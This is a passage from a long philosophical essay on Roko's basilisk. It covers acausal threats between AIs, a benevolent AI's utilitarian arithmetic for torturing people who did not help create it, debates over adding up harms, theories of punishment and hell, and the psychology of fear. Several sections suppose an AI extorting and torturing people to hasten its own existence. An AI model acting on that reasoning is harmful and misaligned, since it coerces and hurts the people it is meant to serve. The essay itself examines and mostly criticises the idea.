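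One objection is that an intelligent AI would foresee this and think for longer before committing. Kokotajlo agrees that the AIs would all do better if they waited, but each gains by committing before the others do. He isn't sure how serious the problem is. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligence could avoid the race by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the weaker claim that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

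Ignorance seems to protect humans from acausal threats, but it would not protect an AI that could read other AIs' code and reason about it accurately. A commenter on Raemon's post accepted that extortion of humans by future AIs probably doesn't work, but was "pretty worried" about what would happen once AIs existed, whether or not they shared human values.

### Would other AIs object?

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, takes a more hopeful view in *Acausal normalcy* (2023). Stories about acausal deals usually have two civilizations simulating each other, including each other's simulations of them, and so on without end. Critch thinks they would save much effort by writing proofs or arguments about what the other would agree to. He also thinks they would gain more by doing what many distant civilizations value than by bargaining with one at a time. Together, these civilizations could settle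 on norms and refuse to trade with those that broke them. Critch compares this to moral philosophy, which people have long done without simulations.

If there were a norm against extortion, an AI considering such a threat would have to count what it would lose by breaking the norm. Raemon finds this idea useful but unsettled, and compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some of them friendly. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* replies that the adults might protect only each other. People have rules against torturing one another but still treat animals terribly, partly because animals can't bargain with them. Superintelligences might similarly exclude humans from the rules that protect one another.

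That would not stop an AI that cared about humans, or about evolved life in general, from acting on our behalf. Yudkowsky suggested in 2010 that a friendly AI could cancel out whatever a blackmailer gained, which would remove the reason for blackmail. The post accepts that even a small risk of this kind could matter. If the threatening AI expected to lose a millionth of the space it could reach, the threat would have to increase its chances of existing by at least as much. The post argues that a millionth is far too high an estimate of the loss, since superintelligences may be so rare that no two ever meet.

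But even a much lower risk than that could leave the AI worse off for making the threat. Suppose all eight billion people alive complied, each made the AI arrive one second sooner, and it could use its resources for ten billion years. It would gain about 250 years, or one part in 40 million of that time. A 1 in 40 million chance of losing everything to another AI would cancel that gain, even if the torture used no resources.

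## Could a benevolent AI be right to torture anyone?

Roko thought the punishment would be unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone equally, so his remark is partly a claim that the punishment would do this. A benevolent AI has to count the pain of the people it tortures, which the calculation for an AI that cares only about its own goals left out.

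### The benevolent AI's calculation

Suppose the AI threatens 1,000 people. Half of them give, and their money brings the AI into existence a day sooner, in time to save the 150,000 people who would have died that day. The other half refuse, and the AI tortures them. If each refuser's suffering is as bad as 100 deaths, the sum looks like this:

- deaths prevented: 150,000
- suffering caused: 500 × 100 = 50,000 deaths' worth

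The benefit is three times the cost, so by this crude test Roko was right. But the result depends on how many of the 500 donors gave only because of the threat. Each donor saved 300 lives on average. If 400 of them would have given anyway, the threat saved only 30,000 lives, and the torture did more harm than good. At least 167 people have to give out of fear for the benefit to exceed the cost.

The sum also counts the deaths as final. An AI that can rebuild dead people in order to torture them could presumably rebuild the 150,000 as well and give them long, happy lives, so they would lose little if it arrived a day late. This argument fails if a rebuilt copy would not really be the person who died, but in that case the dead refusers would have nothing to fear from the AI.

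The result also depends on how bad the torture is. Roko's figure of 1 in 500 called for a sentence of about 42 years. If that much torture is as bad as 100 deaths, and each further year is as bad as the first, the AI breaks even at 126 years. A one-in-a-trillion threat needed 83 billion years, and torturing the 500 refusers for that long would be as bad as about 100 trillion deaths. To make up for it, the AI would have to arrive 1.8 million years sooner.

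The benefits could be much larger, because Roko's AI was supposed to make a good future more likely, not just bring it forward by a day. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes a comment from the original discussion that puts the number of lives at stake at 10⁵⁰. Raising the chance of such a future by one in a trillion would be worth 10³⁸ lives, which far outweighs even 100 trillion deaths. With enough future people, the expected benefit can outweigh any finite amount of torture.

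A benevolent AI couldn't justify endless torture if the torture counts as infinitely bad and the benefit is finite. Any chance that someone would refuse makes the expected harm infinite, so the AI would have to be certain that all 1,000 people would hand over everything they had. (If the good future also lasts for ever, the sum is undefined and can't justify anything.) Making the torture endless therefore strengthens the threat in the target's calculation but leaves the AI unable to justify it. The target has less reason to believe that a benevolent AI will torture her for ever than that it will torture her for 42 years.

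The same test would allow many harms besides torture. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* page imagines self-driving cars that would halve the 1.25 million road deaths a year. He asks why a utilitarian AI wouldn't kill 100,000 opponents of the cars each year, for a net saving of about 500,000 lives. Many people would take that as evidence that something is wrong with adding up harms to different people.

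### Torture and dust specks

In "Torture vs. Dust Specks" (2007), Yudkowsky asked readers to choose between one stranger suffering fifty years of horrible torture and 3↑↑↑3 strangers (the mugger's number with one arrow fewer) each getting a speck of dust in the eye. The speck would irritate each of them for a fraction of a second and have no further effects. He called the answer obvious but didn't say what it was. Hanson chose the torture, and Yudkowsky then agreed with him, blaming the other answer mainly on scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel much the same about a harm however many people it affects.

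Yudkowsky's *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* (2008) argues that our feelings can't multiply, and that when lives are at stake we should "shut up and multiply". It cites a finding that people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. In an Israeli experiment, people gave far more to treat one sick child than to treat a group of eight that included the child, although the treatment cost the same.

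These experiments give us good reason to distrust our feelings about 3↑↑↑3 people, but they don't show that specks and torture belong on the same scale. *How bad is the torture option?*, another LessWrong post, assumes that they do and estimates the exchange rate. It supposes that people have ten perceptions a second, and that a moment of torture is 2¹⁹, or 524,288, times as bad as a dust speck. Fifty years contain about 16 billion such moments (the post gives a tenth of that, apparently by mistake). The torture is then as bad as about eight quadrillion specks, or about a million for every person alive. That number is so much smaller than 3↑↑↑3 that any plausible finite exchange rate would give the same result.

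Parfit offered a better argument for adding up small harms, based on repetition. He considered the claim that we should save one person from a year of pain rather than save any number of others from one minute of the same pain. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) explains that this claim is hard to accept because people who kept acting on it would all end up worse off. Suppose that for each of a million people in turn, we can either spare her a year of pain or spare all the others one minute. If we always help the one, everyone avoids a year of pain but suffers 999,999 separate minutes, or about 1.9 years. The argument helps the AI less, because it depends on everyone taking a turn in both roles, and the refusers would only be tortured.

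A commenter on a LessWrong rerun of *Torture vs. Dust Specks* gave an argument that doesn't rely on repetition. In a small version, four people have pain levels of 0, 0, 1 and 2. Adding one unit to everyone except the first person gives 0, 1, 2 and 3. Adding three units to only the first person gives 3, 0, 1 and 2. Those are the same numbers in a different order, so the two outcomes are equally bad unless one person matters more than another. With a trillion people, the same reasoning makes a tiny added pain for almost everybody as bad as torture for one. But Yudkowsky's specks don't push anyone into torture, whereas this argument needs someone at every level of pain to begin with, so that the last small increase pushes a person who was nearly in torture the rest of the way.

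Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues by small steps that enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on through mutilation to death. If every step holds, some number of headaches is worse than a death. Blocking the argument requires a harm that no number of slightly lesser harms could outweigh. Death is the obvious candidate, but Norcross doubts that anyone who thought about it would prefer the severe mutilation of everybody in the universe to a single death. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, uses a similar sequence to defend choosing the torture over the dust specks.

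Norcross thinks that most of us already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives each year and would only inconvenience people, yet few think we are obliged to impose one. Anyone who does think so has to explain why the limit shouldn't be 40, or 30. Norcross's *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998) adds an argument about risk. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would die. But it is better for all five million to run that risk than to have a headache for a day, and people do take similar risks when they drive out to buy painkillers. So it is better for one person to die than for five million people to have a headache for a day.

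According to *Aggregating harms* (Carlson, 2008), Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption, and his comparison with everyday life is dubious. The sequence of harms has to reach headaches in a finite number of steps. If severity fell from 10 to 9, then to 8.5, 8.25 and so on, each harm would be milder than the last, but none would be milder than 8. The speed limit is also a poor model for the AI's policy, because drivers share both the danger and the convenience.

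### Temkin's continuum

The argument by small steps also assumes that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, which the philosopher Larry Temkin denies. In Stuart Rachels's example, someone suffers two years of excruciating torture. Four years of very slightly milder torture would be worse, and eight years of pain slightly milder than that would be worse still. After 24 doublings, the victim has a mildly annoying hangnail for about 33 million years. Temkin accepts each step but, as *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes him, thinks that a hangnail would be preferable to the torture "no matter how long one lived".

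Temkin uses scores to explain how two years of torture could be worse than a hangnail of any duration. The torture might score 7 for badness, while the hangnail always scores between 0 and 1 because extra time only adds decimal places. Norcross replies that if each stage in the sequence from torture to hangnail is worse than the one before, its score must be higher, so a sequence that starts at 7 can't end below 1.

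Norcross also tries to show directly that a long enough hangnail can be as bad as torture, with two very long-lived people called Lisa and Bart. Lisa chooses a life with two years of torture and 998 years of bliss. Bart chooses 100 years that are just as blissful except for a hangnail. Norcross assumes that neither choice is better than the other. Lisa then extends her life by 10,000 years of bliss and Bart extends his by 10,900 years with the hangnail, and again neither choice is better. In total, Lisa has two years of torture and 10,998 years of bliss, and Bart has 11,000 years of bliss with a hangnail. If their choices were equally good at both stages, their whole lives should be equally good, but Temkin has to say that Lisa's is worse.

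The argument is weakest at the first choice, which assumes that enough bliss can make up for two years of torture. People who believe that nothing can make up for torture will reject that assumption.

An AI that reasoned like Temkin might be unable to decide what to do. In another of Norcross's examples, a trolley driver must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. He thinks the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, so whichever he chooses, he thinks another option is better. An AI that ranked torture, deaths and lesser harms in a circle would have the same problem when choosing how severely to punish.

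### Scanlon's alternative to adding up

According to T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People can object only on behalf of individuals, so Scanlon doesn't add different people's complaints together. In his best-known example, equipment in a television station has fallen on a man called Jones, who is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's.

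The benevolent AI's policy looks much worse when we compare complaints in this way than it did in the sum. A refuser's suffering is as bad as 100 deaths, while each of the 150,000 people who die without the AI loses one life. The refuser therefore has the strongest complaint, and having more people on the other side doesn't strengthen any one person's complaint.

A refuser could have avoided the torture, which arguably weakens her complaint. But she could have done so only by giving up everything she could spare to meet a demand that nobody had made.

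However, Scanlon's approach has trouble explaining why numbers matter. If we can save either one stranger or five, it seems obvious that we should save the five, although none of them has a stronger complaint than the one. Scanlon proposed a solution, but Zhang (2024) considers it a failure in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*. Zhang argues that thinking about individuals should lead us to count numbers in some conflicts but not others. On this view, we should save many lives over one, but no number of people with headaches should outweigh a life.

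Philosophers call this middle position limited aggregation. *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim 2024) discusses the objection from Norcross and Patrick Tomlin that limited aggregation breaks basic rules of rational choice, including the one that Temkin rejects. The position matters here because death is not a trivial harm, even compared with 42 years of torture. Someone could refuse to torture one person, however many dust specks that would prevent, and still think that 150,000 deaths are serious enough to count against the torture of 500 people. Rejecting Yudkowsky's answer about the specks therefore doesn't settle what the AI should do.

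### Putting extreme suffering first

Suffering-focused ethics gives special importance to preventing suffering, and some of its supporters give extreme suffering lexical priority, meaning that no amount of milder suffering can outweigh it. Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, notes that many people share the intuition behind this view but that arguments like the hangnail argument make it seem implausible. If pain can become milder by tiny steps, the view implies that at some point an imperceptibly worse pain outweighs any amount of the pain just below it.

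Center for Reducing Suffering's *Clarifying lexical thresholds* answers that the boundary can be fuzzy. Suffering may be more or less unbearable, with no sharp line, and one case of completely unbearable suffering can still be worse than any amount of perfectly bearable suffering. We can tell day from night without knowing exactly when one becomes the other. This is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the hangnail argument, which can be put in terms of single steps. A defender of the view must still say that at least one of those steps isn't clearly a change for the worse.

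Yudkowsky's more practical objection is that the lower of two lexical levels would never affect any decision, as the example of the donor who had to leave a hundred children in a fire illustrates. He credits the computer scientist Peter Norvig with the same point about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose First Law forbids them to harm people or, through inaction, let people come to harm. If that law had strict priority, the robots would never show any sign of obeying the other two.

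An AI that put preventing extreme suffering first might still torture people if doing so let it arrive sooner, unless it also thought that causing suffering was worse than failing to prevent it. It would not torture anyone to prevent 150,000 painless deaths, but it might do so to relieve people already in agony. Torturing 500 refusers for 42 years adds about 7.7 million days of extreme suffering. If at least 7.7 million people, or about one in a thousand of those now alive, are suffering that badly at any given moment, an AI that arrives a day earlier prevents at least as much agony as it causes.

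### S-risks and extinction

An s-risk is a risk of suffering far greater than all suffering so far. One example is a singleton that tortures trillions of simulated people. Nearly everyone would call that worse than human extinction, but it is less obvious which of the two deserves more effort to prevent.

Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a flourishing future 1,000 and a future of mass torture −1,000. We can either move three percentage points of probability from extinction to the flourishing future, a gain of 30, or move one point from mass torture to the flourishing future, a gain of 20. Someone who adds up value on one scale will reduce the chance of extinction, while someone who gives lexical priority to preventing extreme suffering will reduce the chance of torture, even if the other option could save humanity for certain.

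A strict lexical view ranks painless extinction above a flourishing future with many billions of people, because that future would almost certainly contain some unbearable suffering and an empty universe would contain none. This makes the view an alarming goal for a powerful AI, though supporters can soften it by also giving weight to people's rights or to what they want.

Scanlon's view also treats s-risks as more serious than extinction, but for a different reason. Only the people who would die have a complaint against extinction, since those who never exist have no complaint about not existing, whereas every victim of an s-risk would have an overwhelming one.

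Attitudes to risk can also change the ranking. *Longtermism, risk and extinction* discusses an argument by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that starts with a climbing leader, who should turn back if her group is more cautious than she is. If we owe the same caution to everybody our choices affect, a small chance of a terrible future might make extinction look preferable. The paper replies that a risk-neutral utilitarian has no reason in principle to respect other people's caution. *Incommensurability and intransitivity in longtermism*, an essay from October 2025, goes further and uses Temkin's work to question whether all possible futures fit on a single scale. If they don't, there may be no answer to "How many lives is an s-risk worth?" or to the benevolent AI's calculation.

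### How much punishment does a threat need?

Even a utilitarian who accepts the sum can justify torture only if it is the best act available, not merely one whose benefits match its harms. Jeremy Bentham, who founded modern utilitarianism, applied this reasoning to punishment in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), where he argued that "all punishment in itself is evil" and acceptable only if it prevents something worse.

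Bentham's rules for setting a punishment resemble the reasoning in Roko's problem. He held that a punishment should outweigh whatever the offender gains, and that it should be more severe if it is unlikely to happen, to compensate. The same reasoning turned a 1 in 500 chance into a sentence of 42 years. But he also held that a punishment should never be harsher than these purposes require, and he called one that causes no unnecessary pain "frugal". If 42 years and a day are enough to move the donors, then a sentence of 50 years is wrong, even if its benefits would still outweigh its harm. Endless torture could be frugal only if no lesser punishment would work.

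Bentham also thought that legislators shouldn't punish people when it can't deter anybody. His examples include laws passed after the offence and laws the offender was never told about. Roko's thought experiment assumes that the AI's targets could have worked out the law for themselves, but if they couldn't, Bentham would count the torture as useless. He also pointed out that the idea of a punishment deters people, while carrying it out causes the harm. A benevolent AI therefore has even more reason than a selfish one to prefer a bluff, if its targets would believe one.

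Many people think that punishment should fit what the offender did, whether or not a harsher sentence would deter more people. A potential donor who kept her money has done nothing worse than billions of others who gave nothing, but the AI punishes her and leaves them alone because she knew what was at stake. RationalWiki compares this to the belief that people who never heard of the true religion may be saved, while those who heard and rejected it go to hell.

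It is also hard to blame one donor for when an AI arrives. According to RationalWiki, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross objected that people today have only a very indirect effect on a superintelligence that later machines will design. He compared punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for not foreseeing what her descendants would do. This makes the torture much harder to justify as deserved than as a deterrent, since a utilitarian could in principle punish people who had done nothing wrong.

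### Infinite punishment for finite faults

Theologians and philosophers have argued for centuries about whether endless punishment could be fair. The philosopher David Lewis took up the question late in his life but, according to *God Logical Space* (2015), left only an outline. Philip Kitcher turned it into the essay "Divine Evil", which appeared in 2007, six years after Lewis's death. Most arguments about God and evil concern the suffering God fails to prevent. Lewis thought they neglected something worse, the suffering God inflicts if he sends people to hell. A person can do only a finite amount of wrong in a lifetime, so a punishment that never ends is infinitely out of proportion.

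Lewis then asked what this implies about people who worship such a God. In the passage quoted in *Divine evil*, he granted that many Christians are compassionate and forgive their enemies, but added that they "knowingly worship the perpetrator". They admire someone who tortures, even though they don't torture anyone themselves. In the same passage, Lewis imagined a gentler afterlife in which everybody gets a place that suits their ideals, and atheist philosophers perhaps attend an eternal seminar.

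Lewis's criticism of believers could also apply to people who help to build Roko's AI, though not to Roko, who opposed building such an AI. A donor who gives only because she is terrified resembles someone who obeys a kidnapper, and we might pity her more than blame her. A donor who gives gladly, because she approves of torturing the people who didn't, is much closer to the believers Lewis criticized.

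*The Justice and Goodness of Hell* (2011) separates two objections in Lewis's argument. One is that eternal punishment is unjust, and the other is that even if the damned deserve it, only a monster would create people who could end up damned. The paper uses Thomas Aquinas's account of hell to answer both. The second objection applies more strongly to an AI that tortures simulated copies than to God, because the AI would create its victims in order to torture them. The copies would remember keeping their money, but they would not have existed when there was still a chance to give it.

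Traditional defences of hell don't transfer well to the AI. Some theologians have said that a sin against an infinitely great being deserves infinite punishment, but the AI is not infinitely great, and a refusal to donate harmed only a finite number of people. Others say that the damned keep sinning and so keep deserving punishment, but no one can keep refusing to fund the creation of an AI that already exists. Another view is that God doesn't torture people but lets them choose to be separated from him, which can't justify Roko's AI because it would torture people.

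The debate about hell also involves weighing eternal suffering against its possible benefits. The philosopher Laura Ekstrom argues that the evils of eternal punishment would outweigh any good that came of it, including the value of free will, and that a God who allowed it would be complicit. Rooney disputes her general claim that free will isn't valuable enough to justify the evils that come with it. Believers can at least propose free will as something valuable enough to justify hell. Roko's AI could justify torture only by the benefit of arriving sooner or being more likely to arrive, and if that benefit is finite, it can't outweigh an infinite harm.

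### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky used "friendly" to describe an AI that would preserve what humans value. He rejected the idea that Roko's AI could count as friendly, because torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values. RationalWiki quotes him as putting the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping it exist at "~0". He wrote that if he had expected a particular design to do this, he would have built a different AI, and he asked "what kind of monster or idiot do people take me for?"

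This is in tension with his answer about the dust specks. If human values allow fifty years of torture to spare people a moment's irritation, it isn't obvious why they would forbid torture that saved 150,000 lives. He could reply that somebody has to suffer in the dust-speck problem, whereas an AI that already exists can decline to torture anyone. That is true, but the reply assumes the torture is useless. If the threat had saved lives and could not have worked without the torture, he would need another reason to rule it out.

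He has suggested one in a comment about bargaining, quoted on the Alignment Forum's page, where he argues that sane agents should strongly oppose anyone who threatens to bring about the things others most want to avoid, because nobody should want to live in a world where such tactics are common. An AI that cared about people could accept this and count the damage to everyone's future dealings among the harms of torture. He has also defended absolute rules against torture in politics because he thinks a government would "drive a truck through" any loophole. But that argument is based on distrust of governments, so it would be less persuasive to an AI that trusted its own judgement.

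The reply also assumes that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would reject torture as an incentive. Extrapolation might remove hatred like Fred's, but Roko's AI doesn't hate anyone, and many thoughtful people have approved of harsh punishments, including hell, as a deterrent. They might change their minds on reflection, but nobody has carried out the extrapolation.

Yudkowsky's conclusion probably holds for CEV as he described it. CEV gives extra weight to objections and to strong feelings, so people horrified by torture could block it even if a majority mildly approved. The conclusion doesn't follow for an AI that simply maximizes total well-being, and Roko's objection is much stronger against that sort of AI than against the one he was criticizing.

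Finally, Yudkowsky assumed that the AI's makers would succeed in giving it human values, or would notice in time if they hadn't. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* considers an AI without human values, to which his reply doesn't apply. His plan to build a different AI would work only if the designers discovered what the first one was going to do before they switched it on, because nobody could replace it once it had become a singleton.

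## Why does the threat frighten people who think it improbable?

Someone can agree with Yudkowsky that a friendly AI would never torture anyone and still be afraid that one will. Psychologists have found that fear depends heavily on how bad an outcome is and little on how likely it is. Expected value offers another explanation, since a terrible enough harm can outweigh almost any improbability, but most frightened people probably aren't calculating it.

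### Fear and probability

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock, and to say what they would pay to avoid taking part. Others imagined a chance of losing $20. For some the chance was 1%, and for others it was 99%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, gives the median answers:

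| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |
| Loss of $20 | $1 | $18 |

People offered $10 to avoid a 99% chance of an electric shock and about $7 to avoid a 1% chance, when a proportional offer for the smaller risk would have been about ten cents. They also overpaid to avoid a small chance of losing money, but by much less. Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to focus on an outcome and not on its likelihood when the outcome arouses strong emotions.

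Roko's figure for the chance of punishment was also 1%. If people react to torture as they did to the shock, a 1% chance of it would frighten them nearly as much as a 99% chance. But the participants only imagined the shock, and each saw only one probability. Someone who had to put a price on both chances side by side would probably notice that one was much smaller.

In another experiment from the same paper, forty people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When they had only a 1% chance of getting what they chose, 70% preferred the kiss, but when they were certain to get it, only 35% did. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by a 2018 project called Many Labs 2, and records it as a failure. Among that project's more than 7,000 participants, the kiss was slightly less popular when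 it was unlikely. This result doesn't directly contradict the finding about shocks, because a kiss is a reward, but it is a good reason not to rely on the original paper alone.

Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) provide better evidence in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*. They asked 40 students how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, such as fever, insomnia or memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs, each with some chance of a side effect, and between pairs of gambles that replaced each side effect with a loss of the amount they had named for it. For example, a student who would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia might choose between a 15% chance of fever and a 10% chance of insomnia, and later between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25.

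These choices were the same by the students' own valuations, yet the students reversed their preference 46% of the time. They picked the option with the higher expected value in 61% of the money problems but only 49% of the drug problems. When choosing drugs, they more often seemed to compare the side effects and avoid the worse one, whatever its probability. In a later experiment that tracked what people looked at before they chose, participants paid less attention to the probabilities when the outcomes were side effects.

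A donor who used this rule would compare losing her income with being tortured and give everything, whether the chance of torture was one in a hundred or one in a trillion.

These students never had to take the drugs, but *Money does not stink* describes an experiment in which people gambled with real money and real unpleasant smells, again matched by what each person would pay to avoid a smell. They were less sensitive to probability when gambling with smells than with money. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent experiment with torture, so applying these results to the basilisk means assuming that a pattern found with fevers and bad smells also holds for far worse outcomes.

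Sunstein tested something closer to a mortal threat by asking 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that the risk was of cancer, and others that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". When the risk rose from one in a million to one in 100,000, the average offer rose from about $71 to $194 with the plain description and from about $133 to $241 with the gruesome one. The proportional increase was smaller with the gruesome description, as Sunstein had predicted, but this difference was not statistically significant. On average, both groups offered less than three times as much to remove a risk ten times as large.

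People have trouble telling very small probabilities apart even without strong emotions. In one insurance study that Sunstein cites, people were willing to pay about the same premium for risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. In other experiments, people treated a risk below some threshold as zero but paid far more than its expected cost once it was above the threshold. This may be why some readers laugh at the basilisk while others can't stop thinking about it, even if their estimates of its probability are similar.

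People will also pay much more to cut a risk from 1% to zero than from 4% to 3%. No argument can bring the probability of the basilisk down to exactly zero, so arguments that it is improbable may not reassure an anxious reader of Roko's post. Sunstein quotes an observer of a hazardous waste dispute who found that worried people were reassured only by proof that harm was impossible, not by hearing that it was unlikely.

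### Worry that outlasts the judgement

Probability neglect can occur even when people judge the odds correctly. In a study of risky investments, people took probabilities into account when they said how much they would pay, but the probabilities hardly affected how worried they felt. In other experiments, volunteers waited through a countdown for a possible electric shock. Their bodies reacted more strongly when they expected a more intense shock, but not when they expected a more likely one. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue more generally in *Risk as Feelings* that people's emotional reactions to a risk often diverge from what they think about it.

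A person can put the chance of the basilisk at one in a trillion, decide on that basis to keep all her money, and still lose sleep from fear. Sunstein points out that worry harms the person who suffers it even if it never changes what she does.

Reassuring someone who is frightened may not help much. According to Sunstein, people who discuss a low-probability risk become more concerned about it, even when most of what they hear is trustworthy assurance that the danger is tiny. He suggests that talking about a risk makes it easier to picture. People who hear conflicting accounts of a danger also tend to believe the more alarming one. Most writing about Roko's basilisk explains why it would not work, but every explanation has to describe the torture first.

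The basilisk may also frighten people because it would harm them deliberately. Sunstein describes experiments that compared the risk from nuclear waste, which makes people angry, with the risk from radon, a natural radioactive gas, which mostly doesn't. People felt much more threatened by the waste even when the risk was identical. Outrage had almost as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. An AI that singles out its own supporters for torture seems likely to provoke at least as much outrage as nuclear waste.

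### Fear and duration

Research on how people remember pain suggests that endless torture is not far more frightening to them than a year of it, even if fear responds to how bad an outcome is.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and some extra, but given the choice of which to repeat, 22 of the 32 students chose the longer one. In a second version of the experiment, 24 of 37 did.

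The students remembered the longer trial as less unpleasant because it ended better. On average, they knew it had lasted longer, but they didn't use that knowledge when choosing. Kahneman and colleagues had found the same pattern in patients whose colonoscopies took between 4 and 69 minutes. Patients later judged the procedure mainly by its worst and final moments, and its length made no significant difference, an effect psychologists call duration neglect.

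The victim of endless torture can never look back on it, so these results don't show how bad it would be to endure. Nor do they show that duration is unimportant. Kahneman and colleagues considered the students' choice a mistake, and doubted that anyone would have chosen the extra 30 seconds if offered a dry towel instead.

The results are more relevant to people who only imagine the torture. In an earlier study, participants judged how bad an experience had been for somebody else, using only discomfort ratings taken every five minutes. They rated an experience of 2, 5, 8 and 4 as much less unpleasant than one of 2, 5 and 8, although the first had the same discomfort plus five more minutes of it. Kahneman and colleagues believe that people judge a whole experience by selected moments when they anticipate it as well as when they remember it. Someone who imagines the basilisk probably pictures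 a few seconds in a torture chamber, and those seconds would look the same whether the sentence was 42 years or 83 billion.

Eternity may still add to the fear. Kahneman and colleagues thought that duration might count when an experience is much longer than expected, as endless torture would be. An endless experience also has no final moment that could make it seem better. People who face a painful operation can tell themselves that it will be over by the evening. There is little evidence for this, but "eternal" may frighten people more by ruling out that thought than by making the torture longer.

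### Numbers too large to feel

Feelings about quantities other than time are just as unreliable. The people who would pay little more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one showed scope insensitivity, which Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, attribute to judging value by feeling. People who judge this way respond to what a thing is and hardly notice how much of it there is, while people who calculate respond fairly steadily as the amount increases.

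People's fear may not track either the size of a threat or its probability. A 1 in 500 chance of 42 years of torture is as bad in expectation as about a month of torture. A one-in-a-trillion chance of the same 42 years is as bad in expectation as about a thousandth of a second. Someone who goes by feeling may find the two chances equally frightening because she pictures the same torture in both cases.

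Calculating would help someone who ignores the probability, but it would also expose her to Pascal's mugging. If she takes Yudkowsky's advice to multiply, she will stop treating chances of one in 500 and one in a trillion as the same, but she will also take seriously the difference between 42 years and 10²⁷⁵⁰ years. The basilisk can therefore frighten both people who ignore the probability and people who multiply it by an enormous number.

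Philosophers disagree about whether intuitions about vast quantities deserve any trust. John Broome argued in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that they don't, because even the best philosophers can't intuitively grasp tens of billions of people. On this view, most people's intuition that no number of hangnails could be as bad as two years of torture is weak evidence, because nobody can imagine enough hangnails to judge.

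Theron Pummer's *Intuitions about Large Number Cases* (2013) argues that this intuition has decent support that doesn't depend on grasping or imagining very large numbers. An analogy from arithmetic shows how this could be true. Anyone can see that adding even numbers never produces an odd one, without picturing a trillion of them. Perhaps people can similarly see that hangnails are the wrong kind of harm to add up to torture. The analogy is imperfect because the claim about hangnails, unlike the one about even numbers, can't be proved.

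Pummer's defence doesn't much help someone judge the basilisk, because how much she should fear it depends on the actual sizes of the numbers. She should fear it far more if the chance is one in 500 than if it is one in a trillion, and she can't learn which it is from a general insight into the nature of torture. Broome's warning seems right here, and it applies as much to people who are unmoved by 83 billion years of torture as to people who are terrified by it.

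### A secular hell

Most readers already have a picture of hell, so they don't have to imagine a future AI's torture chamber from scratch. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, by Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies AI and religion, traces how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux*, she calls the story "an example of implicit religion", a term for beliefs and commitments that work like a religion for people who don't consider them religious. She finds it interesting that an "explicitly secular community" is using religious categories.

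The comparison with religion extends well beyond Pascal's wager. Roko's AI raises the dead, if only as simulated copies, and judges them by how they lived. It promises paradise and wants all of people's income, whereas churches have traditionally asked for a tenth. One respondent to a survey of LessWrong readers called the basilisk a "Rational Devil" to match the community's "Rational Messiah", a superintelligent AI that saves everybody.

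Singler also discusses how people expect the singularity, the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, to be a being with its own intentions. The basilisk depends on this expectation, because only something with intentions can hold people to account.

The resemblance to hell could help to explain the fear if it makes the torture easier to picture. Sunstein reports that people worry more about a danger when they can easily picture it, even if it is no more likely. But Singler's analysis is about the story and the community's reactions, and nobody seems to have tested whether people with a religious upbringing find the basilisk more frightening.

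Religious traditions that teach hell usually also teach people how to avoid it, and offer them clergy and fellow believers to turn to, but somebody who came across the basilisk alone on the internet had no such comfort.

The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* goes further than Singler. It treats Roko's idea as a "literal" example of religious belief, together with Way of the Future, a church devoted to AI. That seems an exaggeration, because a religion needs believers and the basilisk has very few. The resemblance to religion also can't show that Roko was wrong, since an argument can resemble a sermon and still be sound. The case against his argument has to rest on the objections about prediction and motive.

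### How people reacted

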